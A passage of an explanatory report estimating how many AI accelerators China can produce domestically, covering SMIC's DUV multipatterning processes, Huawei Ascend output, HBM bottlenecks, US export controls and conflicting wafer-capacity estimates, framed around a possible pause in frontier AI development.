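# How many AI chips China can make on its own: SMIC, Huawei, the memory makers and output during a pause elsewhere

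## What an AI chip is made of and how output is counted

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia, the American market leader, designs its own accelerators and relies on factories in Taiwan and South Korea to make the silicon. China is trying to both design and make accelerators at home, because US export controls prevent it from buying the best foreign ones. Its progress matters for AI governance because it affects how many chips fit for frontier AI work China could add each year if other countries halted frontier AI development for several years and China did not.

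How many AI chips China can make on its own depends on a small group of companies. Huawei, the telecoms firm, designs the Ascend line, the leading Chinese accelerators. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures the processors inside them. Hua Hong, a smaller contract manufacturer in Shanghai, has worked mostly with older technology but is a possible second source. CXMT, China's main maker of computer memory, and XMC, a much smaller one, are starting to produce the stacked memory that accelerators need. Cambricon designs rival accelerators, so it competes with Huawei for SMIC's factory time and CXMT's memory.

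Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes its output of AI chips, so outsiders estimate it from teardowns, trade statistics, equipment purchases and company filings. Many of the estimates come from the research group Epoch AI, which modelled Huawei's production in 2026, and the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) is SemiAnalysis's main study of the subject.

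### From blank wafer to finished unit

Processors are made on wafers, discs of silicon 300 mm across. Analysts state a factory's capacity in wafers per month, the number it can start processing each month. The factory builds transistors and wiring on the wafer layer by layer, printing each layer's pattern with light, a step called lithography. China has machines that use deep-ultraviolet light (DUV), but it cannot buy the newer extreme-ultraviolet machines (EUV), which print finer patterns in a single pass. SMIC instead prints the finest layers in several passes, known as multipatterning, which takes longer and causes more errors.

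Each generation of chip manufacturing technology is called a process node and has a name such as "7nm-class". The number was once the size of a feature on the chip, but it no longer matches any physical dimension. SMIC calls its successive processes N+2, N+3 and N+4, and they range from 7nm-class to roughly 5nm.

When the wafer is finished, the factory tests it and saws it into dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits. The share of dies that work is called the yield, a term also used for memory stacks and finished packages. A die can be at most about 850 mm². Huawei's 2025 accelerator, the Ascend 910C, has two processor dies of about 665 mm² each, and its 2026 Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably moved to smaller dies to improve yield, since a large die is more likely to contain a defect and SMIC's process is less mature than that of TSMC, the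 Taiwanese manufacturer that made many of the 910C's dies.

The memory comes from a different factory than the processor. A processor sits idle when data reaches it too slowly, so leading accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the processor. Its successive generations are HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4. LPDDR is a cheaper substitute that isn't stacked in this way and delivers data more slowly.

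A packaging firm mounts the processor dies and the HBM stacks on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon with thousands of fine copper connections, then encloses the assembly and tests it again. If the package fails, two good processor dies and all its good memory can be lost. A package that passes is a unit, meaning one finished accelerator. People use "chip" for both a die and a unit, which causes a good deal of the confusion about Chinese output.

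### The smallest input sets the output

An accelerator needs all of its parts, so a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Yearly output is the smallest of what the processor dies, the memory and the packaging lines each allow:

*units = packaging yield × the smallest of (good dies ÷ dies per unit), (good stacks ÷ stacks per unit) and (packages the lines can start)*

In a hypothetical country, each accelerator needs two processor dies and four memory stacks. The country's foundry makes 2 million good dies a year, enough for 1 million accelerators. Its memory makers deliver 2.4 million good stacks, enough for 600,000, and its packaging lines can handle 800,000 accelerators. If every package works, the country makes 600,000 accelerators and has 800,000 processor dies left over. Doubling the foundry's output would only add leftover dies. Doubling the memory supply would raise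 output to 800,000 accelerators, where packaging becomes the limit. If one package in ten fails, the original 600,000 falls to 540,000.

Something close to this happened in 2025. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910B, on top of the dies Huawei had already obtained from TSMC. They put Huawei's actual shipments at 805,000 units and attributed the shortfall to a lack of HBM. They forecast an even wider gap for 2026, when China would have enough processor dies for more than 5 million 910Cs, but CXMT's memory alone would be enough for perhaps 250,000 to 300,000.

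Stockpiles and design changes make this rule harder to apply. Dies and memory can be stored, so a company can run for a year or two on parts it bought earlier. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei in 2026 is five times the top of that CXMT-only range, partly because Huawei has leftover foreign memory and partly because it released the 950PR, a version of the 950 that appears to use something like LPDDR instead of HBM. Much of Huawei's foreign stockpile consists of 16 GB stacks, which are too small for the HBM version of the new chip, the 950DT, because each of its four memory sites needs a stack of at least 24 GB. A total count of HBM stacks can therefore overstate how many of the newest accelerators a country can finish.

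### Dies, units and H100-equivalents

AI chips differ so much in speed that the number of units is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. The Ascend 950's peak is about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as roughly half an H100. The 910C has no native support for 8-bit numbers in that format, so Epoch compares it with the H100 on 16-bit numbers instead.

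Epoch's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million units in 2026. Every model in the mix carries two processor dies, so the same production is also 3 million dies. Measured by computing power, it is 880,000 H100-equivalents. The choice of measure matters most in comparisons. Epoch expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million units worth 23 million H100-equivalents in the same year, so Huawei's output would be about a quarter of Nvidia's by units and less than 4% by computing power.

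The number of H100s that an average Huawei chip equals also changes from year to year, and it doesn't always rise. Epoch's totals imply that a 910C is equivalent to about 0.8 of an H100, which is more than the newer 950, a chip with much less silicon. As Huawei shifts production from the 910C to the 950, its unit count can grow faster than its computing power. The 0.8 figure is also too high for some work. An H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but a 910C gets no such gain from the 8-bit format that Epoch uses. For a developer who trains in that format, a 910C would be equivalent to closer to 0.4 of an H100.

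The most serious omission from the H100-equivalent measure is memory. The 950PR and the 950DT have the same H100-equivalent because they share a processor die, but the 950DT moves data to and from memory at 4 terabytes per second and the 950PR at 1.6. Their performance therefore differs greatly on tasks limited by memory bandwidth. Measuring output by memory bandwidth can also raise China's relative standing. In Epoch's projection for 2028, with Huawei using only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output is about 1% of Nvidia's by arithmetic speed and 3.2% by memory bandwidth.

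The count also leaves out networking. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of accelerators working together, and they lose time whenever they wait for one another. Huawei plans to ship a system at the end of 2026 that links up to 8,192 accelerators in one fast network, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. This may make up for some of Huawei's disadvantage, but the company has not published the measurements needed to tell how much.

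The evidence on software is less favorable to Huawei. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on hand, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia's chips. An H100-equivalent is best read as an upper limit on performance, which Nvidia's customers get closer to than Huawei's do.

### The export controls behind the chain

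Export controls by the United States and its allies determine which parts of the supply chain China has to provide for itself. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes EUV machines, and China has no access to them, as MERICS notes in *Semiconductors*. In October 2022 the US government moved from sanctioning particular firms to restricting the whole country. *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes restrictions on advanced chips, supercomputers and the manufacture of advanced semiconductors. Japan and the Netherlands have their own controls on tools, but Patel and colleagues found that these often came six months after the American ones or not at all, which gave Chinese factories time to stock up. The US announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December.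 According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung sent China 7 million stacks between those dates. The December package also contained new "foreign direct product" rules, which extend US controls to goods that other countries make with American technology, as Cleary Trade Watch explained in *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025).

The US has both tightened and loosened its rules on selling finished Nvidia chips to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips up to the level of the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, and began to judge applications case by case. It still presumes refusal for faster chips. The new rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), caps shipments of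 a product to China and Macau at half of what US customers receive. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that a senior Commerce official told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal". Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) reports that in late August Nvidia still expected no data-centre revenue from China.

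Renting is now harder as well. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold for "significant" in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) works out at about 760 H100s. Congress may also ban sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the annual defence bill is set to include a ban of at least 18 months.

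*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China despite the restrictions. Those chips add to what China can use, but not to what it can make. Domestic-only output measures what China can make. It excludes foreign dies and foreign memory, whether stockpiled or smuggled, but allows factory tools built abroad. By this measure, the 2026 total is much smaller. Only about 240,000 of Epoch's 1.5 million units use Chinese HBM, and another 750,000 are 950PRs, whose slower memory could come from CXMT.

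### "Frontier-grade" and "pause"

A frontier-grade chip, in the stricter of the term's two senses, is one that matches the best Nvidia sells that year, and China makes none. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 on 4-bit numbers, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

In the loose sense, a frontier-grade chip is one that can train a frontier model if a developer has enough of them. This sense matters for a pause because a developer short of good chips can, up to a point, use more of the weaker ones. It is also much harder to apply, as Huawei's 950PR shows. Huawei designed the chip for one stage of running a finished model, reading the user's prompt, which puts less strain on memory than writing the answer. Patel and colleagues doubt that chips with such memory suit leading language models at all. Without the 950PR,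 Huawei's 2026 output in the loose sense is about 750,000 units, most of them dependent on foreign memory. Including it doubles the figure.

"Pause" can also mean different things. An agreement might stop only the training of frontier models. Nvidia and its suppliers could then keep making more and better accelerators, and the rest of the world would end the pause with a larger stock of hardware. China would be free to train throughout, and smugglers could still bring in new foreign chips and memory. A broader agreement might also halt the production of AI chips outside China. The strict standard would then stop rising, which would give Huawei a fixed target. China would also lose access to newly made foreign memory, so once its stockpiles ran out, it could add only its domestic-only output.

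## How SMIC makes 7nm-class chips without EUV machines

SMIC's newest process fits slightly more transistors into a square millimetre than TSMC's N6, an improved 7nm process that uses EUV for some layers. SMIC has only DUV machines, so it builds its finest lines out of coarser ones. This method will probably remain worthwhile for only one or two more process generations.

### Making fine lines from coarse ones

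The wavelength of a lithography machine's light largely determines how fine a pattern the machine can print. EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, while the best DUV machines use 193 nm light. These DUV machines shine the light through a thin layer of water on the wafer to sharpen the image, a technique called immersion lithography. In a single exposure, they can print parallel lines with a pitch (the distance from a point on one line to the same point on the next) of about 80 nm. SMIC's newest process has lines with a pitch of about 32 nm, which is far too fine for a single DUV exposure.

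SMIC gets there with self-aligned patterning, which, as Notebookcheck explains, starts from a fairly coarse pattern and multiplies it with thin spacers:

1. The machine prints coarse lines in a temporary material.
2. The factory coats the wafer with a thin film, then etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines. Each line now has a narrow spacer on its left and right.
3. The factory removes the original lines. Two spacers remain for each one, so the pitch is half what it was.
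4. The spacers become the new lines, and a second round halves the pitch again.

One round of spacers is called double patterning, and two rounds are called quadruple patterning. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* for SemiAnalysis, examined slices of a SMIC-made phone processor under an electron microscope. They found that the spacing of its fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry a transistor's current, fits a first pattern with a 128 nm pitch, which two rounds of spacers reduce to 64 and then 32 nm.

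Spacers produce only long parallel stripes, but a circuit needs short pieces that end in particular places, so the factory has to expose the wafer again, sometimes more than once, to cut the stripes. Each round of spacers also adds coating and etching. If a layer needs three exposures instead of one, a lithography machine can finish that layer on only a third as many wafers per hour, which is one reason SMIC's wafer capacity is hard to expand.

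The extra exposures also have to line up with the stripes already on the wafer. According to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, the DUV machines that ASML is allowed to sell to China align to within 1.5 nm at best, while its best models get below 1 nm. In the finest wiring layer of SMIC's newest process, the gaps between wires are only about 10 nm, so a 1.5 nm error uses up roughly 15% of a gap, and each extra pass can add another such error.

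More passes also mean more defects, because a stray particle or a misplaced cut in any of them can ruin a die. These losses compound, so if thirty extra steps each ruined 1% of the dies, only 74% would survive. Even when nothing fails, the lines are less uniform. Ahmad and Wagner found wires in the finest layer that alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width, as expected after two rounds of spacers.

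### From N+1 to N+3

SMIC has not published a roadmap identifying these processes, so outsiders learn about them mainly by cutting open Huawei's Kirin phone processors. SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that SMIC was shipping chips made on N+1, its first 7nm-class process. N+2 came to light in 2023 in the Kirin 9000S. It is reportedly a close copy of TSMC's N7, according to heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. N+2 was a step backwards in manufacturing for Huawei, because TSMC had made the earlier Kirin 9000 on N5, its first 5nm process, until export controls ended the relationship in late 2020. Huawei also used N+2 for the Kirin 9010 and 9020.

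In December 2025 the teardown firm TechInsights found that Huawei's next phone chip, the Kirin 9030, was made on N+3, which it classed as a scaled version of SMIC's 7nm technology. Observers had spent months guessing whether the chip would use a 5nm process, a 6nm process or an improved N+2. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) puts N+3 well short of the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. According to Epoch AI, SMIC also uses N+3 for the Ascend 950 AI chip and will use it for the 960, due in 2027. Ahmad and Wagner add that SMIC is licensing both N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong on government orders.

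### What the teardowns measured

Designers assemble most of a processor from standard cells, small blocks of transistors that all have the same height. The number of cells that fit on a die depends largely on this height and on the gate pitch, the distance between neighbouring transistor gates. Between its N+2 and N+3 processes, SMIC reduced the cell height from 252 to 228 nm and the gate pitch from 63 to 57 nm, which makes a cell about 18% smaller in area.

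Ahmad and Wagner calculate density from two common circuits, a simple logic gate (weighted at 60%) and a one-bit storage circuit (40%). By this measure, N+3 has 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. They put TSMC's N6 at 107.7 million after taking apart a budget phone chip, the MediaTek Helio G99. Their figures scale exactly with cell area, so the same arithmetic gives about 93 million for N+2.

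| Process | Transistors per mm² (millions) | Basis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | about 93 | calculated from cell size | Kirin 9000S, 2023 |
| TSMC N6 | 108 | Ahmad and Wagner's teardown | MediaTek Helio G99 |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | Ahmad and Wagner's teardown | Kirin 9030, 2025; Ascend 950, 2026 |
| SMIC N+4 | 138 | Ahmad and Wagner's theoretical design | probably Ascend 970, late 2028 |
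| SMIC N+5 | 164 | Ahmad and Wagner's theoretical design | none known |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | Epoch AI | Nvidia Rubin, 2026 |

SMIC passed N6 partly by patterning more aggressively. N+3 needs quadruple patterning for its finest wiring layer, while double patterning would be enough for the equivalent layer in N6. Unlike N6, N+3 also places the electrical contact directly on top of the working part of the gate instead of beside it, which allows a shorter cell.

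Both processes also save space by using only two fins per transistor. Fewer fins carry less current, so the transistor switches more slowly. TSMC so also offers a larger three-fin version for the parts of a chip that need speed. Ahmad and Wagner found only the two-fin version in the Kirin 9030. They suspect this is because SMIC has fewer customers and China's design software is more limited.

The Kirin 9030 does worst on power efficiency. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, July 2026) describes a "significant efficiency gap" with foreign rivals. In measurements Ahmad and Wagner published in June 2026, Huawei's fastest processor core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core draws 1 watt and is 20% faster on integer arithmetic, making it more than five times as efficient.

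This comparison exaggerates the difference that manufacturing makes, because it compares a large core running near its limit with a small one that Apple designed to save power. The fast core in Apple's M1 from 2020, which TSMC made on N5, is a fairer match. At about the same 4.5 watts, it is 57% faster than Huawei's core. It does 35% more work per clock cycle, much of it because of Apple's design, and its clock runs about 16% faster. But a core that does more per cycle would normally draw more power, so the better process probably accounts for more of the M1 core's lead than just its faster clock.

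Moving from N+2 to N+3 also did not save power in every type of core. Compared with the Kirin 9020, efficiency on integer work rose by 45% in Huawei's smallest cores but fell by 7% in its middle ones. Neither type held its rated top speed in testing.

### Why Huawei's density figures are higher

Huawei gives much higher transistor densities for its phone chips. Global Times' *Huawei unveils high-performance chip for first time in 6 years* (2026) repeats Huawei's figures of 155 million transistors per square millimetre for the Kirin 9030 and 238 million for its successor, the Kirin 9050 Pro. The Kirin 9030 figure is 36% higher than Ahmad and Wagner's.

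The difference has two causes, and people often mention only the second. The first is that Huawei counts transistors differently. Its roadmap reaches 292 million in 2030 and 400 million in 2031, which Ahmad and Wagner convert to 215 and 295 million on their own measure. Both ratios are about 1.36, the same as for the Kirin 9030. Stacking cannot explain that ratio, because the Kirin 9030 has only one layer of logic. Huawei may be counting a different mix of circuits, but its exact rule is unclear.

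The other reason applies only from the Kirin 9050 Pro onward. Huawei splits parts of that chip's processor between two stacked layers of silicon, then calculates density by dividing the total number of transistors by the chip's footprint. *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) reports Huawei's claim that density rose 55% at the same process node, without finer printing. An independent teardown found a stacked design (Bùi, *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*). On Ahmad and Wagner's measure, 238 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint would be about 175 million.

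Counting this way makes every company's stacked chips look denser. Ahmad and Wagner applied the method to AMD's MI450X, a stacked accelerator from 2026, and got 460 million, well above their converted figure for Huawei in 2031. Stacking shortens wires and can make a chip faster. But Huawei doesn't plan to use it for Ascend accelerators until 2030, so 113 million is the relevant number for its current AI chips.

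### Is it a 5nm process?

Whether N+3 counts as "5nm-like" depends on the measure. TechInsights says it does not, and heise considers it closest to improved versions of TSMC's 7nm process. But 快科技's *华为全新麒麟芯片首发逻辑折叠技术* (2026) reports a Chinese blogger's claim that Kirin chips roughly matched the density of TSMC's 5nm process before Huawei began stacking.

That claim could easily come from mixing up the two ways of counting. Huawei's 155 million is higher than the roughly 138 million that Ahmad and Wagner give for TSMC's N5, but counted their way, N+3 is about 18% less dense than N5. Comparing a single dimension can be even more misleading. N+3's finest wires have a pitch of 32.5 nm, tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's latest laptop processors on its 18A process, which is generations ahead of N+3. Those wires only connect transistors inside a cell, and Ahmad and Wagner themselves call the comparison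 cherry-picked.

For an AI chip, transistor density mostly affects die size. The Ascend 950's 400 mm² processor die would shrink to about 330 mm² with N5's density and about 200 mm² with N3P's, so each wafer would yield more working dies. Density also limits what fits on a die of the maximum size, about 850 mm², which can hold at most 96 billion transistors with N+3 and 190 billion with N3P. The real gains from N5 or N3P would be smaller, because on-chip memory takes up a good part of a processor and TSMC's recent processes have barely shrunk it.

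The label also suggests a level of speed and power use that the Kirin 9030 has not shown. A data centre has a limited power supply, so it can do less work in total if each chip needs more power for the same work. The phone measurements suggest that an Ascend made on N+3 would also fall short of that level. It is harder to estimate by how much, because a phone's cores and an accelerator's arithmetic units are very different circuits.

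Whether N+3 is called a 6nm or a 5nm process makes only a limited difference to Huawei's plans. Huawei wants the Ascend 970 to be four times as fast as the 950, but Epoch AI expects the move to N+4 to add only about 20% to density. Most of the gain would have to come from more or larger dies in each package.

### What is left for DUV: N+4 and N+5

SMIC has not described N+4, so the figure of about 138 million transistors is an estimate of what DUV machines could achieve. Ahmad and Wagner assume that SMIC could cut the cell height to 198 nm by running four wires across each cell instead of five. They also assume a gate pitch of 54 nm, which Intel reached without EUV. The density follows from the smaller cell:

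*113.4 × (57 × 228) ÷ (54 × 198) ≈ 137.8 million transistors per mm²*

This design would need more quadruple patterning. The pitch of the wiring layer that connects neighbouring cells would shrink from 40 nm to about 35 nm, which is too fine for double patterning. The layer below would either need quadruple patterning too or lose some of its wires, which would make circuits harder to lay out. Ahmad and Wagner find each change plausible on its own, but together the changes make N+4 harder than N+3, and they expect N+4 to take longer and cost more. If the Ascend 970 arrives on N+4 in late 2028, Huawei will be back to roughly the density that TSMC offered it in 2020.

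For N+5, SMIC would probably have to move the power wires to the back of the wafer. This frees space on the front, so the cells could shrink to a height of 170 nm while some of the finest wiring became slightly easier to print. The estimated density is 164 million transistors per square millimetre. But SMIC would have to learn to thin the wafer, align patterns on its back with those on its front and open up contacts from behind. Ahmad and Wagner think that beyond N+5, stacking is a better option than shrinking further with DUV.

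Epoch AI expects SMIC to reach both processes within about five years, but to make nothing denser than a 5nm equivalent before the end of the decade. TSMC plans a 1.6nm-class process for 2028 and a 1.4nm-class one for 2029, and Epoch expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's throughout. N+4 would therefore narrow the gap only if a pause also halted chip production outside China.

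### Chinese DUV machines

SMIC's advanced lines depend on DUV machines from ASML, and a domestic alternative is only now appearing. Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (July 2026) reports that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna has begun producing immersion machines. The plan is for about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as the first customers. Aishengna has delivered the first five, and chipmakers are testing them, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). By comparison, ASML makes about 130 a year (James, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026).

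The five machines under test suggest that progress is faster than the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected when it recently predicted commercial-scale Chinese immersion DUV for the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents the news as an embarrassment for the group, but five test machines are not commercial scale. Potkin's source said that they need more testing and remain far behind ASML's. They are 28nm-class machines, so making 7nm-class chips on them would require the same multipatterning, and their alignment accuracy is not yet known. If they work well, they will protect SMIC against a ban on foreign machines or their servicing, but they will not let it print finer features than it can now.

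### A Chinese EUV machine

An EUV machine would remove much of the need for multipatterning, and China has been working on one in secret for years. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype in Shenzhen that a team of former ASML engineers completed in early 2025. The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip when Reuters published the report in December 2025.

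An EUV machine must focus light as well as generate it. ASML's machines generate the light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, then focus it with mirrors that take the German firm Zeiss months to make. Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that the Shenzhen team has struggled to obtain comparable optics. The team has also relied on parts from older ASML machines and on export-restricted components from Japan's Nikon and Canon, which would be hard to obtain in the quantities a production line needs.

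China's EUV light sources are also still weak. James reports that one converts 3.42% of the laser's energy into EUV light, compared with the roughly 5.5% a production machine needs, and that another produces about 100 watts, compared with 600 for ASML's. In October 2026 the startup Langdao Silex showed a source that produces just over 15 watts. Most of its components are Chinese, and Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* puts it three to five years from commercial use. Each wafer needs a certain dose of light, so an exposure at 15 watts takes about forty times as long as one at 600, if everything else is equal.

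The Chinese government wants working chips from the Shenzhen prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Both dates are compatible with Epoch AI's expectation that China will have its own advanced lithography machines only after 2030, because a first working chip comes well before a machine that can process thousands of wafers a month with good yield. The experts cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo 2026) doubt that China will have a viable machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China publicizes its prototypes partly to persuade the US and its allies to ease export controls.

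ASML took 18 years to go from its first EUV prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. China should be quicker because it is copying a working machine, and Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that only the timing was in doubt. But even if China took a third as long as ASML, it would not have commercial EUV chips until 2031. A three-year pause starting in 2027 would be over by then, and SMIC would have used DUV machines throughout. In a ten-year pause, a Chinese EUV machine could matter a great deal.

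## How many advanced wafers China can process

Estimates of how many 7nm-class wafers China could process at the start of 2026 range from under 20,000 to about 45,000 a month. The low figure comes from people in the industry and the high one from an analysts' forecast. SMIC makes nearly all of these wafers but does not list them separately in its accounts.

### The estimates side by side

Nikkei Asia published the low estimate in February 2026. Two people told Nikkei that China was making fewer than 20,000 wafers of relatively advanced chips and aimed to reach 100,000 in one to two years. One of them added that the country wanted another 500,000 by 2030. Nikkei didn't specify whether these numbers are monthly or yearly, but they have to be monthly. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make 2 million dies for the Ascend 910C in 2025. A wafer holds only about 80 dies of that size, so SMIC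 would have needed about 25,000 wafers that year for this chip alone, even if every die had worked.

Patel and colleagues' own estimate, from September 2025, is much higher. They put SMIC's capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these numbers conservative.

The bank UBS told its clients that it expected 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for 2025 and 50,000 to 60,000 "or even higher" for 2026, according to a note quoted in Shilov's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. UBS had heard in the industry that China was aiming for 150,000 to 160,000 a month by the end of 2027.

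| Source | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 and later | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei Asia, February 2026 | – | under 20,000 (start of year) | goal of 100,000 by early 2027 to early 2028; 500,000 more by 2030 | Output at the 7nm or 5nm level, whole country |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 45,000 (end of year) | 60,000 | 80,000 | SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below |
| UBS, quoted by Shilov | 30,000–50,000 | 50,000–60,000 or more | goal of 150,000–160,000 by end of 2027 | Several "advanced" factories, possibly including 28nm |

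### Why they disagree

Both Nikkei Asia and Patel and colleagues describe chips at the 7nm level or finer, so coarser processes such as 14nm could explain the gap between their counts only if Patel and colleagues had included lines that could make 7nm-class chips but were making something else. The disagreement is larger than it first appears, because the lower number covers all of China and the higher one covers only SMIC.

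A better explanation is that Nikkei Asia's sources meant output, while Patel and colleagues meant installed capacity. A factory needs months to bring new machines into production. Even so, an output of 20,000 from a capacity of 45,000 would leave more than half the capacity unused when Chinese chip designers could not get enough wafers. The 45,000 was also a forecast made almost four months ahead, and SMIC may have expanded more slowly than predicted.

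The UBS figures are harder to interpret. Shilov reads them as China's total capacity at 28nm and below, which would leave considerably less for 7nm and so support Nikkei Asia's estimate. But UBS's phrase, "combined capacity expansion", could mean the capacity China adds each year. If the figures are totals, capacity would have to almost triple in 2027 to reach the goal. If they are additions, they add up to 80,000 to 110,000 over two years, and another 40,000 to 80,000 in 2027 would be enough. The second reading therefore seems more natural, and it would put China well above 20,000 by the end of 2025, unless much of the new capacity was for less advanced chips.

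Differences in definition can't reconcile all three estimates. For late 2026, the evidence can't narrow the range much beyond about 20,000 to 60,000 wafers a month. The estimates are closer for 2027, when Patel and colleagues put SMIC at 80,000, so other factories would have to supply only 20,000 for China to reach 100,000. The estimates differ mainly on how much China must expand to get there, which ranges from roughly doubling its capacity if it starts at 45,000 to increasing it fivefold if it starts at 20,000.

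The 2030 target is much less credible. The industry association SEMI expects global capacity at 7nm and below to grow from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028, according to SMM's *SEMI*. China would have to add almost as much in about three years as SEMI expects the whole world to add in four, and do it without EUV machines. Only one person described this target to Nikkei Asia. *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) includes a forecast that China will reach 66% self-sufficiency in advanced chips by 2035, which is hard to reconcile with such a rapid expansion.

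### What SMIC publishes

SMIC had capacity for 1.117 million wafers a month in the third quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). SMIC reports capacity in equivalents of 8-inch wafers, which are older and smaller than the 300 mm wafers used for AI chips. It counts each 300 mm wafer as 2.25 of the smaller ones, according to its *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026). The total would therefore be about 496,000 wafers a month if SMIC made only the 300 mm size. Patel and colleagues' figure of 60,000 would be 12% of that, and Nikkei Asia's figure of 20,000 would be 4%.

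SMIC does not break down its capacity or revenue by process, but it does report wafer revenue by use. In the third quarter, consumer electronics brought in 40.6%, industrial and automotive customers 19.3%, computers and tablets 18.3%, smartphones 14.3%, and connected and wearable devices 7.5%. SMIC has no category for data centres, so an outsider can't tell where Ascend dies would appear. Its interim report lists no research projects more advanced than 28nm, although the company already makes chips on N+3. An executive with direct knowledge told Nikkei Asia that SMIC does not explicitly call any of its facilities "advanced".

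SMIC's AI-driven growth is poor evidence that it is making more accelerators, because when the company talks about AI demand it mostly means other chips. In *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), co-chief executive Zhao Haijun attributes the quarter's unexpectedly high revenue to AI-related products such as power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. The brokerage analysts 付 and 王 (2026) write in *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* that SMIC has been moving capacity from phones and some consumer products to specialty memory and power chips.

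SMIC's rate of expansion is a better test of the estimates. TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026) reports that SMIC added 300 mm capacity of 8,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026. Its total capacity rose by another 20,300 8-inch equivalents a month in the third quarter, or about 9,000 wafers if all the growth was in 300 mm. At that pace, SMIC adds capacity for about 34,000 wafers a month each year, across all products. For Patel and colleagues' forecast to be right, 15,000 to 20,000 of these would have to be advanced, or roughly half, which seems possible. Going from 20,000 to 100,000 advanced wafers a month would take more than two years of SMIC's entire expansion. For China to reach that goal on time, SMIC would have to speed up or convert older lines, or other companies would have to contribute a great deal.

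Revenue is a weaker test, because SMIC does not publish the price of a 7nm-class wafer. At $10,000 a wafer, selling 60,000 a month would bring in $1.8 billion a quarter, about 59% of SMIC's wafer revenue, and the company's other wafers would have to sell for less than half its current average price. Selling 20,000 a month would bring in $600 million, which is much easier to reconcile with SMIC's reported revenue. At $5,000 a wafer, either volume would be consistent with that revenue. The revenue figures therefore count against the high estimate only if SMIC charges a high price.

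SMIC's reported capacity might also leave out wafers from any factory in which it holds only a minority stake. SMIC put $1.31 billion into associated companies in the third quarter, more than the $1.09 billion it spent on its own plant and equipment, and did not name the recipients. Some of its associates are investment funds, so this spending isn't evidence of hidden chip lines.

Hsiao (2026) makes a similar distinction for the whole industry in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*. Chinese factories showed in the first half of 2026 that they could run at full capacity and make money on older processes. Hsiao finds no sign in those results that China had closed the gap in lithography, high-end measuring equipment or the most advanced chips.

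### Hua Hong and the Huawei-linked plants

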